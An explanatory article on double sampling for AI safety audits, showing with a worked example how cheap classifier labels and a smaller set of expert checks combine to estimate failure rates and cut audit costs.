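# Using imperfect automated classifiers to reduce audit sample sizes for AI safety properties

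## Why direct audits are expensive and a classifier alone is not enough

Double sampling is a statistical method for estimating how common something is by combining an accurate but expensive measurement with a cheap but error-prone one. The investigator applies the cheap measurement to a large sample and the accurate one to a small part of that sample, then uses the items measured both ways to correct the cheap results. Statisticians developed the method decades before large language models existed. It is useful for AI safety because auditors have both kinds of measurement. Human experts judge a system's outputs well but slowly, while automated classifiers, often language models themselves, judge them less reliably at almost no cost.

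These audits check rules such as "the assistant does not give dangerous medical advice". Few systems keep such a rule every time, so the auditor asks how often the system breaks it. The *failure rate*, p, is the share of outputs in the audited population that actually break the rule. Often the auditor also has a limit for p. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) frames the task as a test of whether the failure rate is below a tolerance set by the user, with a cap on the chance of passing a system that exceeds it.

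The example used throughout is invented. An auditor wants to find the failure rate of an assistant that produces a very large number of outputs, 5% of which are failures. A *gold-standard check* is a trusted judgement of one output, usually by human experts. It costs $20, and the auditor treats the result as the truth. A classifier label costs $0.02. The classifier flags 90% of the failures, which is its *sensitivity*. It leaves 95% of the good outputs unflagged, which is its *specificity*, and wrongly flags the other 5%.

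Real prices vary widely. *Metric Match* (2026) puts an expert oncologist's labour at up to $500 an hour, and at that rate $20 buys less than two and a half minutes. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports about 8.3 cents per label for crowd workers who marked TikTok comments for hate speech and a tenth of a cent for the language model GPT-5.2, a roughly eightyfold gap. The example's thousandfold gap fits audits in which only a specialist can tell whether the rule was broken.

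### What a direct audit costs

The simplest audit ignores the classifier. The auditor draws n outputs at random, has experts check every one, and reports the share that failed. A second random sample would give a slightly different share, and a third another. The *standard error* is the typical size of this scatter: the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated samples. Each check has a yes-or-no result with variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent checks divides the variance by n, so

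standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

Suppose the auditor wants a standard error of one percentage point. Solving for n gives

n = p(1 − p) / (standard error)² = 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475.

At $20 each, 475 checks cost $9,500. Auditors usually report the result as a *95% confidence interval*, which extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from roughly 3% to 7%. If many auditors each drew their own sample and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. An interval from 3% to 7% is fairly wide, and narrowing it is expensive because the standard error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of checks, n. Halving the standard error takes four times as many checks, so the audit would need 1,900 checks and cost $38,000.

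*PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how language models adapt to the user's state, includes a real audit of about this size. Human raters reviewed 360 safety cases and found 13 failures, a rate of 3.61% with a 95% interval from 1.94% to 6.10%. That precision is respectable for the overall rate, but estimates for individual models or conditions are much less precise. Claude had 3 failures in 90 cases, with a 95% interval from 0.69% to 9.43%. One experimental condition produced 6 failures in 72 cases and another produced 1 in 72, a sixfold difference that chance could still explain.

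### Ruling out rare failures

For serious harms a rate of 5% would be far too high, and the auditor may want to show that the rate is below, say, 1 in 1,000. The cheapest possible evidence for this is a run of checks without a single failure. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent checks all come up clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim 95% confidence, the auditor needs this chance to be at most 5% for a system sitting exactly at the limit:

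0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

That requires 2,995 clean checks, which cost $59,900. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same number of checks, and 299 for a limit of 1 in 100.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the condition reduces to np ≈ 3. After n checks without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. This rule, known as the *rule of three*, comes from medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its use, under regulatory requirements, for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues,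 1995) presented the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or no complications in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but cannot rule out lower rates.

For an AI audit at $20 a check, the bill grows in step with the rarity of the failure:

| Limit to show | Clean checks needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $5,980 |
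| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $59,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $599,120 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | $5,991,440 |

These figures assume that the audit finds no failures. If it finds one, the auditor needs about 4,740 checks in total to support the limit of 1 in 1,000. Even a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 checks without a failure. To pass reliably, a system would need a failure rate far below the limit, or the audit would have to be far larger.

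Public safety benchmarks fall well short of these sizes. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 items. AdvBench, a widely cited set of adversarial prompts, has 520, and a model that fails 1 time in 1,000 would show no failures on it 59% of the time. A result with no failures supports the claim that the failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%, which is useful for common harms but provides very little information about rare ones.

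This assumes that the checks are independent, but often they are not. Benchmark builders tend to write many prompts from one template, and a model that fails on one variant will probably fail on the others. The standard correction, which Kaur applies to AI evaluations, multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With ten prompts per template, a correlation of only 0.1 gives a factor of 1.9. The auditor who needed 475 independent checks would then need about 900, at a cost of $18,000, for the same one-point standard error.

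### Why the classifier's own count misleads

The obvious way out is to let the classifier do the whole job. For $2,000 it can label 100,000 outputs. In the running example the labels would, on average, fall out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Good outputs | 4,750 | 90,250 | 95,000 |
| All outputs | 9,250 | 90,750 | 100,000 |

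The classifier flags 9.25% of outputs when 5% are failures. Good outputs outnumber failures nineteen to one, so when the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, more than half of its flags are false alarms.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula for the raw score of a language model that serves as a classifier (a *judge*, in the usual term). Rewritten for failures, it is

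expected share flagged = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

With the example's figures, this is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0925. The formula does not depend on the number of outputs, so labelling more of them narrows the interval without correcting the error. If the classifier labels 100 outputs and flags the expected share, the ordinary 95% interval runs from about 3.6% to 14.9%, which includes the true 5%. At 1,000 outputs, the interval runs from 7.5% to 11.0% and no longer includes the true value. At 100,000, it runs from 9.07% to 9.43%, which is more than four percentage points too high.

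At low failure rates, the example's classifier overcounts failures, which errs on the side of caution but doesn't help an auditor much. It flags 5.85% of outputs from a system that fails 1 time in 100 and about 5.09% from a system that fails 1 time in 1,000. The failure rates differ by a factor of ten, but the flag rates are close because most of the flags are false alarms. An auditor couldn't use a flag rate that stays above 5% to show that a failure rate is below 0.1%.

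The raw count can also be too low. Lee and colleagues show that the error changes sign at a particular true rate. For the example's classifier that rate is one third, so the raw count is too high below it and too low above it. A different classifier can undercount even when failures are rare. One with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99% would flag 3.95% of outputs in the running example, where the true rate is 5%, so the system would look safer than it is. This classifier is still the better one by the usual measure, accuracy, since it labels 97% of outputs correctly against just under 95% for the original.

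Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a classifier estimates a failure rate, though researchers often cite it. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), which proposes a safety training method, justifies using GPT-4o as a safety judge by citing earlier work in which such judges agreed with humans about 80% of the time. Suppose a judge with exactly 80% agreement labels outputs of which 5% are failures. It could flag anywhere from 15% to 25% of them, depending on how many of its mistakes are misses and how many are false alarms. A classifier that never flags anything would agree with humans on 95% of the outputs, but its estimated failure rate would be zero.

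Work in 2023 on *design-based supervised learning*, a method that lets social scientists use machine-made labels of documents in statistical analysis, showed that using such labels without correction gave substantial bias and invalid confidence intervals, which contain the true value less often than their stated rate. This happened even when 80 to 90% of the labels were correct. Feng and colleagues write that most current work still treats the judge's output as the truth, which they call "blind trust". *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) also finds that researchers routinely report raw judge scores with neither a correction nor an interval.

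Fiedler also gives an example of how this can distort a comparison. Two language models answered mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and their true accuracies differed by 0.3 percentage points. Based on the raw labels from a third model, Mistral Large, the gap was 4.6 points in the opposite direction.

An auditor who knew the classifier's sensitivity and specificity exactly could solve the formula above for p and remove the bias. Taking these values from someone else's evaluation is risky because they can change with the system under audit. Fiedler measured Mistral Large as a judge of biology answers, using sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a judge no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect one. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. (The classifier in the running example would score 0.85.) The auditor therefore needs some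 gold-standard checks on outputs from the system under audit.

### The idea of double sampling

Double sampling provides those checks at an affordable cost. The auditor has the classifier label a large random sample, sends a small random part of that sample to the experts as well, and counts how often the two disagree and in which direction. The large sample gives a precise estimate of the share of outputs that the classifier flags, and the small one shows how far that share is from the truth. Jerzy Neyman, a founder of modern survey methods, set out a theory of double sampling that *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations* describes as his last contribution to the field. In 1970, Aaron Tenenbein treated the yes-or-no case with two measuring devices, one expensive and exact, the other cheap and prone to misclassify.

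## How double sampling combines classifier labels with gold-standard checks

*Estimation from Binomial Data with Classifiers of Known and Unknown Imperfections* (Johnson and Kotz, 1986) points out that an imperfect classifier's labels determine only the share of outputs it flags, no matter how many labels it produces. The 9.25% flag rate in the running example could come from a system that fails 9.25% of the time and a perfect classifier, or from a system that never fails and a classifier that wrongly flags 9.25% of good outputs. Checking some of the labelled outputs by hand tells these cases apart.

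### Tenenbein's estimate, step by step

The auditor proceeds as follows.

1. Draw N outputs at random from the population and have the classifier label them all. Call the flagged share F.
2. Draw n of these N outputs at random, ignoring their labels, and give each a gold-standard check.
3. Sort the n checked outputs into a two-by-two table of classifier label against true status.
4. From the table, work out the share of flagged outputs that truly failed (a) and the share of unflagged outputs that truly failed (b).

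The estimate weights the two shares by how common flagged and unflagged outputs are in the large sample:

estimate of p = F × a + (1 − F) × b.

Suppose the auditor pays $200 for 10,000 classifier labels and $8,000 for 400 gold-standard checks. The classifier flags 940 of the 10,000 outputs, so F is 9.4%. The 400 checked outputs come out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
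| True failures | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| Good outputs | 22 | 354 | 376 |
| All checked outputs | 43 | 357 | 400 |

Among the flagged outputs, 21 of 43 failed, or 48.8%. Among the unflagged ones, 3 of 357 failed, or 0.84%. The estimate is therefore

0.094 × 0.488 + 0.906 × 0.0084 = 0.0535, or 5.35%.

An auditor who ignored the classifier would report 24 failures in 400, or 6.0%. This differs from the double-sampling estimate because 10.75% of the 400 checked outputs happen to be flagged, compared with 9.4% of the full 10,000. Flagged outputs fail far more often than unflagged ones, so the small sample probably contains too many failures as well. Tenenbein's formula takes the failure rate in each group from the small sample and the group sizes from the large one.

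This is the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the value of p that, together with the best-fitting sensitivity and specificity, makes the observed counts most probable. Tzavidis and Lin, in *Estimating from Cross-sectional Categorical Data Subject to Misclassification and Double Sampling*, compute the same estimate iteratively. They treat the true status of the unchecked outputs as missing data, fill it in using provisional values for the failure rate and the classifier's error rates, re-estimate those rates, and repeat until the rates stop changing. Their procedure takes longer but is easier to extend to more complicated data.

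### How much the classifier contributes

In large samples, the variance of Tenenbein's estimate is

p(1 − p) × [ (1 − K)/n + K/N ].

K is the squared correlation between the classifier's labels and the gold-standard labels. It runs from 0 for a useless classifier to 1 for a perfect one. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give a formula for it which, in the terms used here, is

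K = p(1 − p) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / [ flag rate × (1 − flag rate) ].

For the running example this is 0.0475 × 0.85² / (0.0925 × 0.9075), or about 0.41.

The variance formula splits the variation among outputs into two parts. One part comes from the difference in failure rate between flagged and unflagged outputs, which in the example is 48.6% against 0.55%. The other part is the variation within each group, which the label can't explain because all outputs in a group have the same label. K is the between-group share of the total variation. The classifier's labels on N outputs determine the group sizes, so the formula divides the between-group part by N. Only the n gold-standard checks show which outputs within a group are failures, so the formula divides the within-group part by n.

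Erdem's doctoral thesis, *Three Phase Sampling for Misclassified Binary Data* (1984), extends Tenenbein's scheme and calls K the classifier's reliability coefficient. Erdem shows that if K is 0, the classifier labels add nothing and the auditor has the precision of n checks, while if K is 1, each label is worth as much as a check and the auditor has the precision of N checks. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) relates K to power analysis, the planning of sample sizes, where the share of checks saved is at most about K.

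With 10,000 labels, 400 checks and the true values of the running example, the formula gives a standard error of 0.85 percentage points. The 400 checks alone would give 1.09. A real auditor doesn't know the true values and has to estimate them. Using estimates from the table above, K is 0.39 and the standard error is 0.89 points, so the 95% interval is about 3.6% to 7.1%. The checks alone would give an interval of 3.7% to 8.3%.

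A classifier can have a higher K than another even if it scores lower on other measures of quality. The alternative classifier from the previous section has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%, so its sensitivity plus specificity minus one is 0.59, well below the 0.85 of the main example. Its K is still slightly higher, at 0.44, because it raises few false alarms, which lower K a lot when only 5% of outputs are failures.

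Erdem's extension adds a middle layer. In the thesis's crop survey example, satellite images cover every location, aerial photographs cover some, and ground visits cover fewer still. The variance has the same form as before, but with three terms instead of two. Each layer has its own weight and sample size, and the weights sum to one. An AI auditor could use three layers in the same way, with a small classifier, a larger and more expensive model, and human experts.

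These variance formulas hold for large samples, but audits are often small. Erdem simulated the three-layer scheme with only 25 true checks per survey, running 100 surveys in each of twelve settings. The average estimate was slightly below the true rate in eight settings, by at most 1.55 percentage points, at a true rate of 25%. Erdem attributes a downward tendency to the rule for empty cells, which treats a group as free of positives if no checked item has that pair of labels. Erdem's variance estimates from the formula were close to the actual spread of the simulated estimates. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* likewise reports noticeable departures from its formulas only below 20 gold-standard labels. Neither result covers very rare failures, where even several hundred checks may find none.

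### The modern estimators in the same notation

Machine-learning researchers have returned to this problem since 2023, mostly under other names. Their estimators look different from Tenenbein's but are closely related. We can write them all using two more symbols. Among the n checked outputs, f is the share that were flagged (10.75% in the table), and d, the direct estimate, is the share that failed (6.0%).

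*Prediction-powered inference* averages the classifier's labels over the large sample and subtracts the error measured on the gold-standard sample:

estimate = F − (f − d).

In the table, the classifier flagged 10.75% of the checked outputs, but only 6.0% had failed, so it overcounted by 4.75 percentage points. Subtracting this from 9.4% gives an estimate of 4.65%. The method is useful because the auditor doesn't need to model the classifier's errors. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions come from a black box and are badly biased.

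Being right on average does not make an estimate precise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, list it as a limitation of the original method that inaccurate predictions can give wider intervals than the gold-standard labels alone. They add a weight, λ, that sets how far the classifier's labels count:

estimate = d + λ × (F − f).

At λ = 0 the auditor ignores the classifier, and at λ = 1 the method is plain prediction-powered inference. The estimate is unbiased for any weight λ fixed in advance (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026), so the auditor can pick the weight that gives the smallest variance. In practice the weight also has to be estimated from the data, which introduces a small bias that disappears as the sample grows.

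The *Rogan–Gladen correction*, published in 1978, is the standard way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It solves the formula for the raw flag rate for p:

estimate = (F + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the table, the sensitivity is 21/24, or 87.5%, and the specificity is 354/376, or 94.1%. The corrected estimate is 4.35%. Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for language-model judges.

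*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods and derives an *efficient estimator*, which has the smallest large-sample variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach without further assumptions. The estimator replaces each classifier label with the failure rate among checked outputs that received that label, averages these rates over all N outputs, and adds the average leftover error on the checked outputs. With yes-or-no labels, the leftover errors cancel exactly, and the result is F × a + (1 − F) × b, which is Tenenbein's 1970 estimate.

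The tuned version of prediction-powered inference leads to the same place. Its best weight, once N is much larger than n, is a − b, the gap between the failure rates of flagged and unflagged outputs. The table gives 0.488 − 0.008 = 0.480, and 6.0% + 0.480 × (9.4% − 10.75%) is again 5.35%. (Chen and colleagues take F from the unchecked outputs only, which changes the best weight slightly and leaves the tuned estimate as it was.)

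For yes-or-no labels, a random gold-standard sample and a classifier better than guessing, Chen and colleagues prove the following order of large-sample variances:

efficient estimator = maximum likelihood = tuned prediction-powered inference < plain prediction-powered inference < Rogan–Gladen.

Plain prediction-powered inference and Rogan–Gladen tie only if the classifier is perfect.

The equalities hold only when the labels are yes or no. If the classifier gives a severity score from 1 to 5, using a single weight means assuming that the true average rises linearly with the score. Chen and colleagues simulated scores that violated this assumption. All the corrected estimators kept their coverage, but those that estimated a separate average for each score, or fitted a smooth curve, gave shorter intervals than the tuned estimator.

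### When a correction is worse than none

The proved order leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to ignore the classifier labels and use only the gold-standard checks. In the running example, this does better than two of the corrections. The table below assumes unlimited classifier labels, the most favourable case for every correction. Dividing the variance per check by n gives the variance of the estimate.

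| Method | Weight on (F − f) | Variance per gold-standard check | Standard error with 400 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenenbein / tuned / efficient | 0.48 | 0.028 | 0.84 points |
| Direct checking | 0 | 0.0475 | 1.09 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 1 | 0.051 | 1.13 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.18 | 0.069 | 1.31 points |

The column of weights explains the ranking. When the auditor estimates sensitivity and specificity from the same n checks, the Rogan–Gladen formula can also be written as d + λ × (F − f), with λ equal to 1 / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). All four methods therefore adjust the direct estimate for the gap between the flag rates of the large and small samples, and differ only in how strongly they adjust it.

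If the small sample contains one percentage point too many flagged outputs, it will contain about 0.48 points too many failures, because roughly half of the flagged outputs are false alarms. The best adjustment therefore subtracts 0.48 points from the estimated failure rate. Plain prediction-powered inference subtracts a full point and Rogan–Gladen subtracts 1.18, so both overshoot. The added variance grows with the square of the distance from the best adjustment. Subtracting a full point is 0.52 away and subtracting nothing is 0.48 away, so the full adjustment is slightly worse than ignoring the classifier. The same is true of any adjustment above 0.96 points, which is twice the best one.

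The comparison can change with a different classifier. For the one with 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity, just over three quarters of the flagged outputs would be true failures. The best weight is 0.74, and plain prediction-powered inference has a variance of 0.029 per check, close to the optimum of 0.027. Rogan–Gladen now has a weight of 1.69, and its variance is still higher, at 0.061. With unlimited classifier labels, Rogan–Gladen beats direct checking only if K is above one half.

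An auditor cannot know in advance whether a classifier will improve or reduce efficiency, which is a good reason to use the tuned estimator by default. Poor predictions can make the plain estimator less efficient, as the running example shows, although *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes them as merely failing to improve efficiency. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) points out that adding more inaccurate predictions can make the inference worse.

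Chen and colleagues compared these estimators on simulated samples of 2,000 items with true rates from 10% to 90%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity were between 60% and 80%, and 1%, 5% or 10% of the items were treated as checked. The tuned and efficient estimators typically gave intervals 35 to 55% narrower than plain prediction-powered inference. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the best ones, because that estimator divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The divisor is then 0.2, which magnifies every error in the numerator fivefold.

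They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website on which people compare two models' answers and pick the better. Claude Opus 4 faced three rivals, with 414 to 494 votes for each pairing, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges. Chen and colleagues treated a random 10% of the votes as the gold standard, hid the others, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate had these average widths:

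| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Tuned, efficient and maximum likelihood | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals were so wide that they ruled out almost none of the possible win rates between 0 and 1. The raw judge labels did worse, because their narrow intervals never contained the true win rate for several combinations of judge and rival.

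This is good evidence for the order of the corrections, but not for savings. A tenth of the votes is only 41 to 49 votes, and without a judge, the textbook 90% interval from that many votes is about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges were weak, with sensitivity plus specificity minus one between 0.14 and 0.46, which gives a K of roughly 0.02 to 0.2 when votes are evenly split. A K that low leaves very little to gain, and the uncertainty from estimating the judges' error rates on a few dozen votes can easily cancel that gain.

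### Trading some bias for less variance

In large samples, the efficient estimator is the most precise an auditor can use without making assumptions about the classifier. Shen and colleagues add assumptions to try to improve on it in small samples. Their method, *constrained maximum likelihood*, estimates the failure rate together with the classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate, as Tenenbein's does, but keeps those two classifier rates within set ranges. With few gold-standard checks, an unconstrained fit can give implausible classifier error rates, which distort the estimated failure rate.

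The ranges come from the gold-standard sample and narrow as more items are checked. For each rate, Shen and colleagues first assume that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then update with the observed counts and keep the central range that holds 75% of the resulting probability. For the table of 400 checks, the range would be about 76% to 92% for the sensitivity and about 4.7% to 7.5% for the false-positive rate.

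The method introduces some bias, so Shen and colleagues judge it by its *mean squared error*, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. They tested it on two sets of human labels, one for estimating how often a small language model misclassified toxic comments and the other for estimating how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers. In both, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of the efficient and tuned estimators. An auditor could get the same improvement by checking about a tenth more outputs. A second version groups the outputs by the judge's confidence and fits separate error rates for each group. It cut the mean squared error by up to about 23% on the toxic comments and about 30% on the unsafe answers. The gains were largest when there were the fewest human labels.

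Shen and colleagues analyse the simplest constraint, in which the auditor fixes the two classifier rates at single values. If the values are right, the standard error in the running example, with 10,000 labels and 400 checks, falls from 0.85 to 0.33 points. Wrong values bias the estimate however much data the auditor collects, and this bias can outweigh the gain in precision.

Suppose the auditor fixes the false-positive rate at 5% when it is really 6%. By their formula, the estimated failure rate is then about one percentage point too high, an error larger than the standard error of the unconstrained estimate. An equal mistake in the sensitivity shifts the estimate by only about a twentieth of a point, because good outputs outnumber failures nineteen to one.

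A slightly wrong constraint can reduce error in a small audit but increase it in a large one. If the true false-positive rate is 5.5%, the constrained estimate has a root-mean-square error of about 0.61 points at 400 checks, compared with 0.86 for the unconstrained estimate. With four times as many checks and labels, the error is about 0.54 points with the constraint and 0.43 without it.

Ranges reduce the problem, since a range can be slightly off-centre and still contain the true value. But Shen and colleagues' proofs cover only fixed values, and the evidence for ranges computed from the same checks used in the fit is experimental. A lower mean squared error also doesn't make a confidence interval valid. The method may be useful to an auditor who only wants a good estimate from a few dozen checks, but an auditor who has to defend a stated error rate would do better to use the unconstrained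 estimate.

### The assumption that protects the result

Tenenbein's estimate and the tuned estimator require remarkably little of the classifier. It can be biased, opaque and wrong in ways that nobody has modelled. What protects the result is an assumption about the sampling: the gold-standard subsample is random and comes from the same population as the large sample. The auditor measures failure rates among flagged and unflagged outputs in the subsample and applies them to everything else, so the two groups have to look alike in both places. (Checking flagged outputs at a higher rate is allowed, provided the auditor knows the rates and corrects for them.)

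Auditors can easily break this assumption without noticing. Suppose the experts check only outputs that users reported, and users report failures at twice the rate of good outputs, whether or not the classifier flagged them. In the running example, about 65% of flagged outputs and 1.1% of unflagged ones in the checked sample would then be failures, compared with true rates of 48.6% and 0.55%. Tenenbein's formula would estimate the overall failure rate at 7.0% on average. Checking more reported outputs would narrow the interval around this estimate without correcting the bias.

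According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, the method's validity depends on generating predictions independently of the data used for inference. For crop surveys, Erdem likewise advised collecting the fallible labels before the true ones, because adjusting the fallible results to match the truth exaggerates their accuracy. An auditor would make the same mistake by rewriting the judge's prompt until the judge's labels match the experts' on the 400 checked outputs, then using those 400 outputs to measure the judge's errors. The judge would look more accurate on them than it is on the other 9,600. Using a separate set of checked outputs to develop the prompt avoids this.

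Rogan–Gladen is the one correction here that an auditor can apply without checking any outputs of the system under audit, because the classifier's sensitivity and specificity can be estimated from other data. Tzavidis and Lin call such data an *external* validation sample. Their example is a large American income survey whose organisers measured the accuracy of answers by checking those of one firm's employees against company records. If the classifier makes different errors on the system under audit, the estimated failure rate can even be negative. For example, with an assumed false-positive rate of 5% and sensitivity of 90%, an auditor whose classifier flags 4% of outputs would estimate a failure rate of −1.2%.

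More often the result is wrong but plausible. Fiedler simulated a comparison of two models whose true accuracies differed by five points, using a judge's error rates on one model to correct its labels on both. The judge was weak on the first model, where its sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.3 (1 is chance level). When the sum reached 1.6 on the second model, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the difference was more biased than the uncorrected one, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. Tuned prediction-powered inference, which used gold-standard labels from each model, stayed comparatively stable throughout.

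## How many gold-standard checks a classifier can save

Double sampling's cost savings over direct checking depend on K, the squared correlation between classifier labels and gold-standard checks, and R, the price of a check divided by the price of a label. In the running example, K is 0.41 and R is 1,000.

### The best split of the budget

Suppose direct checking would need n₀ checks to reach the precision the auditor wants. By the variance formula for Tenenbein's estimate, n checks and N classifier labels give the same precision if

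(1 − K)/n + K/N = 1/n₀.

Many pairs of n and N satisfy this equation. At the cheapest pair, a dollar spent on checks reduces the variance exactly as much as a dollar spent on labels, since otherwise the auditor could gain by moving money from one to the other. One more check lowers the left-hand side by about (1 − K)/n² and one more label lowers it by about K/N², but the check costs R times as much. Setting the two reductions per dollar equal gives

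N/n = √( R × K / (1 − K) ).

Substituting this into the first equation gives the number of checks and the total cost:

n = n₀ × √(1 − K) × ( √(1 − K) + √(K/R) ),

cost relative to direct checking = ( √(1 − K) + √(K/R) )².

In the running example, the best ratio is about 26 labels per check. For a standard error of one percentage point, 288 checks and 7,580 labels replace the 475 checks of the direct audit. The checks cost $5,760 and the labels $152. The total cost falls from $9,500 to about $5,910, a saving of 38%.

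The auditor doesn't need to hit this ratio exactly. An audit with 2,000 labels needs 311 checks and costs $6,260, while one with 20,000 labels needs 284 checks and costs $6,080. Going much further is wasteful, since 100,000 labels only reduce the number of checks to 282 and raise the total cost to $7,640.

Field scientists used rules of this kind long before anyone audited language models. Ahmed and Bonham's *Optimum Allocation in Multivariate Double Sampling for Biomass Estimation* gives the split between direct and indirect measurements that minimises variance for a fixed cost, and refers to a 1963 textbook by Cochran for the variances. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) brought the idea to social science, with human subjects as the gold standard and language models' predictions of their behaviour as the cheap measurement.

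*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) states the rule in a form that is easy to check after a pilot. The gold-standard sample's share of the variance should equal its share of the budget. The paper's own experiments did not meet this condition. They used GPT-5 as the gold standard and a small GPT-4.1 model, about 16 times cheaper, as the judge. With 1,000 judged prompts and 50 gold-standard labels, the labels made up about 44% of the cost but about 90% of the variance. The best design would have sent about 17% of the prompts to GPT-5 instead of 5%. By the same figures, it would have reached the same precision for about a quarter less money.

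### When the classifier pays for itself

Double sampling is cheaper than direct checking when the relative cost is below one. Rearranging that condition gives a break-even value for K:

K > 4R / (R + 1)².

If a gold-standard check costs 1,000 times as much as a classifier label, the classifier is worth using if K exceeds 0.004. The threshold rises to 0.039 at a cost ratio of 100 and to 0.33 at a ratio of 10. Almost any informative classifier is therefore worth using when a human specialist does the checking, but a mediocre one may not be when the gold standard is a larger model.

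The table shows the saving in total cost at the best split. The last column is the limit if labels were free.

| K | Saving at R = 10 | Saving at R = 1,000 | Saving with free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 6% | 38% | 41% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 67% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 62% | 88% | 90% |

At a 5% failure rate, a classifier with 90% sensitivity would reach a K of 0.7 if it wrongly flagged about 1.2% of good outputs instead of 5%. A K of 0.9 is much harder to reach, but a classifier could do it by catching 95% of failures and wrongly flagging only 1 good output in 400. Under the formula, the audit would then need about 52 checks instead of 475, with between two and three failures among them on average. That is too few failures to trust a large-sample variance formula, so the 88% in the table is optimistic for an audit of this size.

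The formula also leaves out the cost of developing the classifier. The running example saves about $3,590, the cost of 180 checks. An auditor who used 180 separate checked outputs to write and test the judge's prompt would have saved nothing. The development cost matters less in larger audits, because halving the standard error quadruples the saving.

These figures all assume the tuned estimator. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) derive the best fixed checking rate for an estimator that instead gives the classifier's labels full weight, as plain prediction-powered inference does. They compare the classifier's mean squared error, which for yes-or-no labels is its error rate, with the variance of the true results. If the error is close to or above the variance, their rule is to check every output and drop the classifier.

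In the running example, the classifier mislabels 5.25% of outputs (0.0525), which exceeds the variance of the true results (0.0475). An auditor following the rule would therefore reject the classifier, even though it saves 38% of gold-standard checks when its labels are weighted correctly. The alternative classifier from earlier sections, with 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity, mislabels only 2.95% of outputs. Under the rule, the auditor would check about 4% of the outputs it labelled and save 35%, compared with 40% using the tuned estimator.

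### The floor under the number of checks

The auditor needs at least (1 − K) × n₀ checks, no matter how many labels they buy, because they can learn how often flagged and unflagged outputs fail only from checks. In the running example, this minimum is 281 checks, only seven fewer than in the cheapest design.

Once an audit is this close to the floor, a better classifier helps far more than extra labels. If a classifier with a K of 0.7 cost ten times as much, at 20 cents a label, the audit would cost about $3,790 instead of $5,910. Using a larger model as the judge, or running it for longer on each output, would make sense if that removed most of the false alarms.

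Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same relationship to plan studies. The investigator first works out how many human ratings the study would need without a model, then estimates K from earlier data, and finally looks for affordable combinations of human and model ratings that give the same precision. Kim's formula can be rearranged into the first equation in this section.

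In Kim's main example, the target is the precision of 200 human ratings, and K is 0.7. With 2,000 model ratings, 65 human ratings are enough. With 100 human ratings, only about 400 model ratings are needed. At least 60 human ratings are needed, however many model ratings are used. At the running example's prices, the design with 65 human ratings would cost $1,340, compared with $4,000 for 200 human ratings. The cheapest design, with 63 human ratings and about 3,040 model ratings, would save only about $20 more.

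Kim also shows how quickly the benefit of extra model ratings shrinks. For a target of 100 ratings and a K of 0.8, going from 200 to 400 model ratings cuts the number of human ratings needed from 33 to 25. With a K of 0.1, the same doubling cuts it from 95 to 92.

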